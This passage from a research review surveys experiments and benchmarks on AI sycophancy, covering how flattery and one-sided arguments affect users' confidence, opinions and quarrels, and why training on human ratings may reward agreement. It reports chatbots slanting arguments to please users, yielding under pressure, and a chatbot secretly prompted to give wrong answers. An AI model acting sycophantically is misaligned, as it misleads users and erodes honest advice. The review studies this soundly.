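On the other 23 tasks, extra sycophancy did raise confidence. People became 0.12 standard deviations more certain of their decision after a baseline chat and 0.19 after a more sycophantic one, a clearly significant difference. These tasks have no answer key, so nobody can tell whether the added certainty was justified.

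The experiment's best evidence for the usual worry about sycophancy may be in an appendix to the paper. Participants also rated how sure they were that the best choice lay above or below a certain point, such as giving the stranger more than $1.50. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.12 standard deviations further apart on this rating than with no chat (p < .01). With the baseline chatbot, they ended up slightly closer together than with no chat, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The extra sycophancy made people surer of their own side but did not move their choices further that way.

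This resembles Batista and Griffiths's prediction that a sycophantic assistant raises confidence without changing accuracy, but the effect is far smaller than in their model. The ratings also can't show whether people became overconfident, because Conlon and Schwardmann report the changes in units of standard deviation and don't compare how sure people were with how often they were right.

### A small dislike of extra sycophancy

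After each chat, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower than the baseline one for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, knowing that their answer might decide whether they got it. About 65% wanted the same one, and extra sycophancy lowered this share by 1.5 percentage points, a drop that was only marginally significant.

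These differences are tiny. The model mattered more to people, who rated GPT-5.2 about 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that companies have little reason to make their chatbots more sycophantic, though this doesn't mean that people would prefer less sycophancy than the baseline chatbot offered. The participants were also discussing problems set by researchers, and people who want reassurance about their own decisions might feel differently.

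### Why an ordinary chat might have helped

Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline chatbot helped because it gave people useful information despite its slant. Convergence was greater in baseline chats where the chatbot stated more checkable facts and, for tasks with right answers, where it mentioned a number close to the correct one. Convergence was smaller in chats with a larger share of supporting arguments. Flattery predicted less of the variation between chats than supporting arguments did, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts affected people's certainty more than validation did.

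These are correlations, and participants helped to steer the chats. A person who already had doubts may have asked for more facts, and might have changed her mind anyway. Conlon and Schwardmann partly address this by examining the chatbots' replies to the ready-made opening messages, before any participant could influence them. The chats produced less convergence where these first replies were more supportive (p = .004). This is better evidence, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

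Time to think is another possible explanation. People in the no-chat control went straight to their decision, while the others spent about three more minutes on the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann found no link between the length of a chat and how much people converged. But nearly every chat lasted between two and a half and four minutes, so that result doesn't show what three minutes of thinking alone would have done. A control group that spent the same time writing notes would test this explanation.

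The results for regular AI users give some support to their theory that people correct for sycophancy. Among people who used AI tools at least weekly, the baseline chat narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among the rest (p = .02). Regular users may have learned to discount the flattery. But they also found the chats much more useful and enjoyable, so they may just have paid more attention to the advice. How often people used AI was not randomised, so the two groups may also differ in other ways.

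The chats were also too short to test the kind of spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated. The chatbots sent about four and a half replies on average, far fewer than an undecided user in that simulation needs to become nearly certain of a falsehood. Each task started afresh, so the results may not apply to someone who returns to the same theory every evening for a month.

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice tends to improve judgement. Their evidence supports a small improvement from short chats about unfamiliar problems with right answers, compared with no chat.

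### When the assistant is deliberately wrong

An assistant can also make people less accurate than they would be alone, if it gives them wrong answers and they believe it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often this happens. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempts people into quick wrong answers. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

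In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult GPT-4o, which they did on just over half of the questions. For each question, a hidden prompt made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

When people consulted the chatbot, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. As a result, people with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% of questions correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people working alone.

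Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100. If the chatbot was right about half of the time, as the design intended, people with access got about 51% of the questions right, slightly more than people working alone. On these figures, they were also more overconfident, because their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone.

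By the same arithmetic, a chatbot would raise average accuracy on this test if it were right more than about 36% of the time. The threshold is that low because a right answer from the chatbot added 25 points and a wrong one subtracted only 14. Wrong answers lowered accuracy less because most people working alone got these questions wrong anyway. The threshold would be higher on questions that people usually get right, or if users trusted a reliable chatbot even more.

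### Reliance is not sycophancy

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was not sycophantic, because its answers were chosen at random, regardless of what the user thought. Suppose one person answers the bat-and-ball problem with 10 cents, which is wrong, and another with 5 cents, which is right. A faulty chatbot that tells them both 10 cents confirms the first person's mistake and may talk the second out of the right answer. A sycophantic chatbot would agree with each of them, so it would leave the first person wrong but would not mislead the second.

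The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% shows how heavily people rely on a chatbot, even when it contradicts a correct answer they would have reached alone. It therefore can't be used to estimate the harm from sycophancy. Heavy reliance could make sycophancy more harmful, since people who seldom question a chatbot are unlikely to notice when it only repeats their own view. Shaw and Nave found that people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

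Their third experiment tested whether people rely on a chatbot less blindly when they have a reason to be careful. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for every right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. For comparison, everyone also answered one question without the chatbot.

| Share of right answers | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
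|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People with payment and feedback rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. They also did better overall, but they still scored about 19 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than with no chatbot.

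This matters for Conlon and Schwardmann's idea that people learn to correct for sycophancy. Even immediate feedback on every answer only partly corrected people's reliance, and someone asking for advice at home rarely gets feedback. Sycophancy may be easier to learn about, though, because it is a steady slant, while the errors in this experiment came at random.

In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and they were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. They were still more likely to be right when they felt surer.

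### Law school questions with an ordinary chatbot

An ordinary chatbot is meant to answer every question correctly, so its mistakes are neither random nor deliberate. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested people on 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. In the second study, 245 people had to consult GPT-4o at least once on each question, while 207 worked without it. Both groups expected extra pay for accurately estimating how many questions they had got right.

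| Out of 20 questions | With GPT-4o | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated right answers | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The chatbot raised people's scores by more than three and a half questions and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount. People without AI overestimated themselves just as much as people with it. The research nevertheless has a reputation for showing that AI makes people overestimate themselves, and Aalto University announced it under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

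The second study's comparison is fairer than the first's. The first study suggested that people are more overconfident when they use AI, but it compared its 246 chatbot users with a group from other researchers' earlier work, who were not offered extra pay for an accurate estimate.

Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to which of their answers were right. In the first study, people with the chatbot reported an average confidence of 82 out of 100 in their right answers and 77 in their wrong ones.

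The higher scores may not reflect better reasoning by the people themselves, because GPT-4o did much of the reasoning. It averaged 13.7 when it answered the questions alone, slightly more than the people using it. In the first study, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

Using a chatbot may also affect how well people reason later without it. Fernandes and colleagues cite research by Bastani and others in which students did 48% better on mathematics problems with ChatGPT, but 17% worse than a control group in later exams. None of the experiments by Conlon and Schwardmann, Shaw and Nave, or Fernandes and colleagues included a later test of that kind. They measured decisions made with a chatbot's help, and a person could make better decisions with that help while getting worse at reasoning alone.

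### An experiment on slanted answers and praise

Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot differed from the less sycophantic one in its arguments, agreement and flattery at once. Raux, Zuo and Aral are running an experiment at MIT that separates the content of the advice from its tone. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, they distinguish numerical sycophancy, which moves an answer closer to the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which offers flattery and reassurance whether or not the answer is right.

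Suppose a user guesses that the tax on $50,000 is $15,000. An assistant that replies $12,000, when it would otherwise have said $10,500, is numerically sycophantic. One that calls the guess very sensible but gives the correct $10,500 is only verbally sycophantic. The praise might even help, if it makes the user more willing to accept the correction. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of this in their transcripts, but they could only compare chats that happened to differ in verbal sycophancy.

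The MIT team plans to measure both kinds of sycophancy in leading models. It will then give people assistants with different levels of sycophancy and measure how far people's opinions move and how good their decisions are. The assistants' answers will involve both kinds, so the experiment can separate their effects only if some people get one kind without the other. The team will also ask people how confident they are at the start and how much sycophancy they notice. It appears not to have published any results by early December 2026.

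## Opinions and personal conflicts, where no answer is marked correct

People also talk to chatbots about their political opinions and their quarrels with friends. Researchers have no answer key for these subjects, so their experiments can show whether a sycophantic assistant makes people surer of their views or more pleased with themselves, but not whether it makes them less accurate.

Some changes are still hard to defend. Suppose supporters and opponents of gun control each talk to a chatbot that agrees with them, and the supporters become surer that stricter laws would save lives while the opponents become surer that they wouldn't. One group must have become surer of something false, even if nobody knows which.

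### Political opinions after a short chat

Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. PsyPost describes the four groups:

- A default chatbot discussed gun control without any special instructions.
- A sycophantic chatbot had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's view of gun control.
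- A disagreeable chatbot had instructions to question that view and open the participant up to others.
- A control chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats.

Participants rated their support for gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the chat. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that, compared with the control chat, the sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity (how far a view lies from neutral) by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points. These effects are small, but they followed a single brief conversation about subjects on which many Americans have long held settled views.

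The sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Of the findings in the three experiments, this is the closest to a demonstrable mistake. A few minutes' conversation about immigration can't have made anyone more intelligent, so unless people had been underrating themselves, their ratings became less accurate.

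Rathje and colleagues expected the default chatbot to make views more extreme too, but it had no significant effect on extremity. The sycophantic chatbot's effect was itself under three points, and the experiment could have missed a default chatbot effect half that size. Conlon and Schwardmann's description of the result as "no effect of standard models", which would agree with their own results, is therefore a little too strong. Still, the default chatbot clearly didn't polarise people in the way many had feared.

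### One-sided facts and validation

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated what a chatbot tells people from how it treats them. It dropped the default chatbot and split the sycophantic and disagreeable ones into versions with and without facts. The table gives invented replies to someone who favours gun control.

| Chatbot | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Cites studies that link stricter laws to fewer deaths | Calls her view thoughtful and humane |
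| Disagreeable | Cites studies that found no such link | Asks whether she has considered how gun owners feel |

When the chatbots supplied facts, people ended up with more extreme views after talking to the sycophantic version than after talking to the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots supplied no facts. People's certainty also depended on the one-sided facts, while their enjoyment of the chat depended on validation.

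This comparison suggests that being told you are right has little effect on a political opinion unless some evidence comes with it. If so, a company that removed the compliments but kept the same selection of facts would have a less enjoyable chatbot that hardened opinions just as much. Both chatbots in the comparison were slanted, so praise and criticism without facts could in principle have moved people by the same amount in the same direction, but it is hard to see why they would.

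### Quarrels with other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found much larger effects when people discussed personal conflicts. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026 and reports three experiments with 2,405 participants.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four disputes, but participants didn't know that. They read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the forum. Then they wrote a message to the other person and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

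In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. The table shows how much ratings after endorsement differed from ratings after disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
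| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

All six differences were highly significant. In the live chat, participants' average rating for feeling in the right was about 5.2 after affirmation and about 4.2 after disapproval. Cheng and colleagues also found an apology or an admission of fault in half of the messages that participants wrote to the other person after affirmation, compared with three-quarters of those written after disapproval.

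Neither a warm, human-like tone nor a label saying whether a person or an AI had written the reply changed either rating. Omissions in the replies may matter more. The affirming replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which resembles the selective evidence in the political experiments.

### What the disapproving chatbot contributes

That table compares an assistant that takes the user's side with one that takes the other side. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral assistant or a group that received no advice, so affirmation may have made people more convinced, disapproval may have made them less convinced, or both. Conlon and Schwardmann make the same objection. They treat the study as evidence that a company could build a persuasive AI, not as evidence about how using AI compares with not using it.

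Rathje and colleagues included a control group, so we can roughly separate the effect of the sycophantic chatbot from that of the disagreeable one. The two chatbots left people about five points apart on extremity, and a little over half of that gap came from the sycophantic one. If quarrels worked the same way, affirmation in the live chat would have raised people's conviction by about half a point on the seven-point scale. This is a guess, since political extremity is a different outcome from conviction in a quarrel.

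Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. They also checked that their affirming chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Of the two chatbots in the live chat, the affirming one is therefore probably closer to what people use at home.

Whether the extra conviction was a mistake depends on who was right. In the imagined disputes, people who felt more in the right moved away from the forum's verdict, which is a consensus, though not a correct answer in the way that 43% is for the marble problem. The live chats, which were about participants' real conflicts, had no verdict. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so the disapproving chatbot misled them, and an apology from them would not obviously be an improvement.

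Ibrahim and colleagues, whose co-authors include Cheng and Lee, later added the missing neutral assistant. They had 1,099 people discuss conflict scenarios with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. For the neutral chatbot, they gave GPT-4o no instructions about whose side to take, then deleted any validating language in a second pass. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those with the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

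This weakens the case that affirmation itself distorts how people see a quarrel, but it doesn't overturn the result in *Science*. Blame and perspective-taking are related to feeling in the right and wanting to apologise, but they aren't the same. And if people hear neutrality as approval, a neutral chatbot may produce some of the same effect as an affirming one, so comparing the two would understate the effect of affirmation.

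### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim and colleagues' main experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version, each time choosing from a list of 16 personal topics. The researchers wrote the topics so that agreeing with the user could do harm. In each, the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

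People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their perspectives than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. We would expect this pattern if a good part of the gap in the *Science* study came from disapproval.

The sycophantic chatbot also did not make people rate themselves more favourably against the average person than the neutral one did (p = .263), and they showed only a marginal tendency to rate themselves above particular people in their lives (p = .080). This conflicts with Rathje and colleagues' result on self-ratings. One possible reason is that Rathje and colleagues looked for an effect straight after a chat, and a brief lift in self-regard might not show up in a survey at the end of three weeks. The topics also differed. A chatbot can give a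 user new facts about immigration, but when she discusses her sister it has only what she has told it.

Some effects did last. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. They were more inclined to act on its advice and became nearly as willing to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Stable certainty doesn't rule out worse decisions, because a person can follow bad advice without feeling unusually certain.

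Each conversation started afresh, so this experiment did not test the spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated either.

### Default chatbots beside validating and challenging ones

Hall and Hart (2026), in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*, tested whether an ordinary chatbot behaves more like a validating one or a challenging one. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with an ordinary, validating or challenging chatbot. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the validating one on liking, enjoyment and engagement.

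Longer replies are weak evidence of better thinking. When a chatbot's message is a question about what you would lose by not calling your partner, it invites a longer answer than a statement that your feelings are valid, and participants may have used some of the extra words to defend themselves. Lee notes that the experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. Lee also discloses writing the blog with AI, and the post gives no effect sizes, so "resembled" could cover a fairly wide range of results.

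Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern in a study of opinions run alongside their email experiment. In this study, 200 people discussed stronger content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, each with one of the same four assistants. The accuracy-first assistant is a fairer comparison than a disapproving one because it was instructed to disagree only where appropriate.

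| Assistant | Changed opinion rating | Moved further from neutral | Lost confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The figures are shares of discussions. People changed their opinions about equally often with every assistant (p = .671), and average confidence rose by similar amounts. The clearest difference was that the odds of a fall in confidence were about five times as high with the accuracy-first assistant as with the default one. This difference is uncertain, because the overall test across the four assistants narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes tested (p = .056). Confidence also fell more often with the strongly sycophantic assistant than with the default one, which no simple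 account of sycophancy would predict.

These two studies may be compatible with Rathje and colleagues' finding that a sycophantic chatbot had a significant effect on extremity and a default one did not. Hall and Hart measured liking and engagement, and a default chatbot could validate people as warmly as a sycophantic one, and so be just as enjoyable, without changing their opinions, because it gives a more balanced set of facts. Naveed and Fain had no control group, so they can't tell whether their default assistant changed opinions compared with no discussion.

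### Whether people notice, trust and prefer sycophancy

Most participants don't seem to recognise sycophancy as a bias. In Rathje and colleagues' study, participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, though the researchers had slanted both. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often called the affirming AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". Most students in the debugging experiment didn't notice the sycophancy either.

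Scepticism may not help much either. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, people trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written, but it swayed them just as much.

Outside experiments, some users do notice sycophancy, and they disagree about whether it is a problem. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour, and some users compared it to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers recommended. Only 1.3% described a loss of trust. One of those users had been convinced that a project would succeed, but lost that confidence after learning that the chatbot was built to please.

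Early evidence suggested that sycophancy would drive users away. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) had people answer factual questions with either a sycophantic version of ChatGPT or the standard one, then let them choose whether to keep using it. Those given the sycophantic version reported less trust in it and relied on it less often than those given the standard one. Later studies mostly report the opposite, but they used different comparisons.

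| Study | Sycophantic assistant compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving | More trusted, and people 13% more likely to return |
| Rathje and colleagues | Disagreeable | Preferred and chosen more often |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral and challenging | Chosen by 54.6% of 500 people |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | No significant difference in trust or satisfaction |
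| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | Rated very slightly less useful and enjoyable |
| Carro | Default | Less trusted |

People prefer a sycophantic assistant to one that challenges them or stays neutral, but not to an ordinary one, which already agrees with them a good deal. Carro's result is therefore less of an outlier than it looks. It is stronger than the results of the other two comparisons with a default assistant, perhaps because participants could check factual answers and catch the chatbot agreeing with something false, which they can't do when discussing a matter of opinion such as a four-day week.

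The preference also has little to do with how good people think the advice is. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels. Those who chose the sycophantic one were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging one more often said its advice was the most objective.

Naveed and Fain's participants gave the accuracy-first assistant an average of 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the default one. They also rated it as less respectful than any of the others, although its instructions told it to stay respectful. Its manner and its willingness to disagree changed together, so the low ratings could reflect either. Teaching an accurate assistant to disagree more gracefully could make it more popular, but only if its manner was part of the problem.

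## How agreeable ordinary assistants are when tested without people

The default assistants in the two main experiments ran on three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.2. Researchers have tested many more models by sending them a set of standard messages, because this costs very little, while testing a model on people takes hundreds of participants. The results suggest that Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was fairly typical of assistants in use in late 2026. They provide much less evidence on whether other assistants would choose examples as GPT-5.1-Chat did in the rule-discovery experiment.

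### Sixty messages to 102 models

Conlon and Schwardmann compared their baseline chatbot with 102 other models from 17 companies. These included the models behind the leading chat products of September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model received the same system prompt and the same 60 opening messages, two for each of the thirty tasks. Both messages in a pair described the same decision, but the users leaned in opposite directions. In one pair, for example, both users had $3 to share with a stranger, but one leaned towards sending a substantial amount and the other towards sending little or nothing. A language model then counted the supporting and opposing arguments, as in the human experiment.

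Testing both leanings separates sycophancy from the merits of the decision. Suppose a model always gives three arguments for generosity and one against. Then 75% of its arguments support the generous user and 25% support the stingy user, which averages 50%. An average above 50% means the arguments changed with the user's leaning.

All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments. On average, they also agreed with users and flattered them. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the chatbot with the more sycophantic prompt. So an unusually frank chatbot can't explain Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that ordinary chats did little harm.

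The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. Sycophancy has fallen by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year over that period (p = .766), which implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 1.8 points to a rise of about 1.3. Even if it rose by 1.3 points a year, it would take more than ten years to increase by the 15 points that separated the two chatbots in the human experiment.

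The test settings made little difference. Three models each gave a similar share of supporting arguments whether they reasoned a little or a lot before answering. The baseline chatbot's share also hardly changed when Conlon and Schwardmann removed either the statement that it was in a research study or the instruction to keep its replies short.

The scoring probably understates the slant, because Conlon and Schwardmann counted a reply as perfectly balanced when the rater found no argument on either side, which happened in 27% of cases. A model that often gives no arguments could therefore look less sycophantic than one that gives them more often.

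### What happens after the first reply

First replies, which no user has yet steered, were reasonably representative of the short chats in the human experiment. The baseline chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to include an argument in its first reply if the argument supported the user's leaning, and 29 points more likely to include it in a whole conversation.

But a first reply can't show whether an assistant gives in when a user insists. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 scenarios in which another language model played the user. The simulated user sent five messages, adapting them to the assistant's replies.

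They explain their scoring with the example of a team leader who wants to complain that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant replies that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. It fails if it then calls the delay deliberate just because the team leader insists on support. It also fails if it refuses to change its mind when the team leader produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to withholding work. Some earlier tests counted any change of answer as sycophancy, which would reward an assistant for ignoring good evidence.

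Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models on a benchmark and found that the models tended to yield under sustained pressure, so an acceptable first reply doesn't guarantee acceptable later ones. When instructed to put accuracy first, the models became cold and dismissive instead. The benchmark doesn't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers chose difficult cases. They built two versions of each scenario and, if a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one.

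Real conversations give a better idea of how often assistants are sycophantic. In a 2026 Anthropic report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, an automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

The 9% figure is compatible with the finding that all 102 models are sycophantic, because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic's classifier flagged replies that failed to push back, gave way when challenged or praised too much. Conlon and Schwardmann measured slant in the choice of arguments, which a reply can have without doing any of those things. Since one-sided facts seem to affect people's certainty more than praise does, a classifier like Anthropic's could miss much of the sycophancy that affects reasoning.

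Anthropic later reported that its model Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but that its replies were slightly more often too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This resembles the trade-off that Pulipaka and colleagues found.

### Why an assistant might choose confirming examples

Batista and Griffiths suggest four possible reasons why an ordinary assistant might answer the guess "even numbers going up by two" with 8 10 12:

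- The assistant takes the user's request for help as a request to verify the guess, so it looks for examples that fit.
- Its training taught it that people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.
- Language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and 8 10 12 follows more naturally from that guess than 38 6 72 does.
- A user's stated opinion changes how the model processes the question internally, and overrides what it learned in training.

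Several of these could be true at once, and the rule-discovery experiment can't separate them. Researchers have studied the effect of ratings the longest. Companies commonly ask people to compare pairs of replies and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which reply people would choose. They then train the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 such comparisons. They tested 23 features of a reply, such as politeness and truthfulness, and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The effect was modest, since no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful replies.

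The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 was less reliable. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive reply that agreed above a bare correction 95% of the time. This was probably partly because the persuasive reply was more detailed, since the bare correction was little more than a statement that the claim seemed wrong. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

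Optimising replies for this preference model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Claude 2 was trained against the preference model, it increasingly slanted its feedback towards what users liked and repeated more of their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, some forms of sycophancy fell. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this training, so human ratings were probably not the only cause.

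### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in training can quickly alter how agreeable an ordinary assistant is. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. One Reddit user reported that it described a joke business idea as genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

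OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the update included several changes, the episode can't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

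OpenAI's checks before release did not include a specific test for sycophancy. Its other automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, liked their more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the baseline. The update changed more than sycophancy, so OpenAI's testers may have liked it for other reasons. Still, an experiment on "ordinary ChatGPT" in the last week of April 2025 could have had a different result if run a week later. Conlon and Schwardmann's trend probably doesn't reflect short-lived updates like this one, because they tested models that companies still offered in 2026.

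### Models that play the game themselves

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven models on Wason's game without a user for them to agree with. Based on the ratios in their paper, between 58% and 88% of each model's tests fitted its current guess.

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, gave 12 models a word version of the game, partly because the 2-4-6 problem is probably in their training data. In one game, the model sees the names of a bat, a bird and a tarsier, and has to discover that the hidden category is "animals". As in Wason's task, a model whose guess is too narrow, such as "vertebrates", has to try something outside that guess, such as three insects.

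Models that answer without first writing out their reasoning used confirming tests 66% to 82% of the time, and the best of them won 41% of its games. GPT-5.2-Chat, which does reason first, used confirming tests only 27% of the time and won 75%. Across the 12 models, those that used confirming tests more often won fewer games (a correlation of −0.78). However, two small models that also reason first won only 12% and 21%.

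More capable models may both choose better tests and draw better conclusions from them, so this correlation doesn't show how much the choice of tests matters. In Jhaveri and colleagues' study, turning on reasoning in the model Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its share of confirming tests rose from 67% to 88%.

Besides telling models to try opposites, Jhaveri and colleagues tried asking them for two rules, the hidden rule and a second rule covering every triple that breaks it. With either instruction, models usually ran fewer confirming tests, but the rise in average success from 42% to 56% comes from the six models that reasoned before answering. The other five averaged 19% success without special instructions, 25% with the opposites instruction and 13% with the two-rule instruction.

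Training can make the change last without special instructions. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on tests it had produced under the opposites instruction, and its success without the instruction rose from 41% to 64%. Its success also rose from 57% to 77% on a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine. A smaller model trained the same way did not improve significantly on the second task.

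These studies show that many models tend to confirm their own guesses even when there is no user to agree with. But they don't show that this habit explains the results of the rule-discovery experiment. Neither study tested GPT-5.1-Chat, the model used in that experiment, and the closely related GPT-5.2-Chat mostly tried to disprove its own guesses. If GPT-5.1-Chat does the same without a user, its poor choice of examples in the experiment is more likely due to the user's guess than to such a habit.

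Researchers could investigate this without recruiting anyone. They could ask the assistant for examples of the "all even" rule with no guess, with a guess from the user, and with the same guess from someone else. If it supplied triples like 8 10 12 equally often in all three situations, the user's guess would not be the cause. If it supplied them more often when there was a guess, but equally often for either person's guess, it would be following whatever was in the conversation. Only a stronger effect for the user's guess would point to sycophancy.

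### Whether it matters who reads the answer

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran a similar test with factual questions. They gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly, along with a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models often adopted the wrong answer even when the claim came from someone other than the user. They did so more often when the source seemed reliable. The same pattern appeared when the claim came after the model had given the right answer.

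The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But telling them that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference, so they don't seem to have been adjusting their answers to please a reader. Training on people's ratings could still be responsible for their agreement with users, since a model that learned to agree might keep doing so when no user will see the answer.

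The findings also complicate attempts to make assistants less sycophantic. The next table shows how often two Claude models adopted a suggested answer that differed from their own. Half of the suggestions were correct, so an ideal assistant would have adopted some of them.

| Model | Suggestion from the user | Suggestion from a trustworthy source |
|---|---|---|
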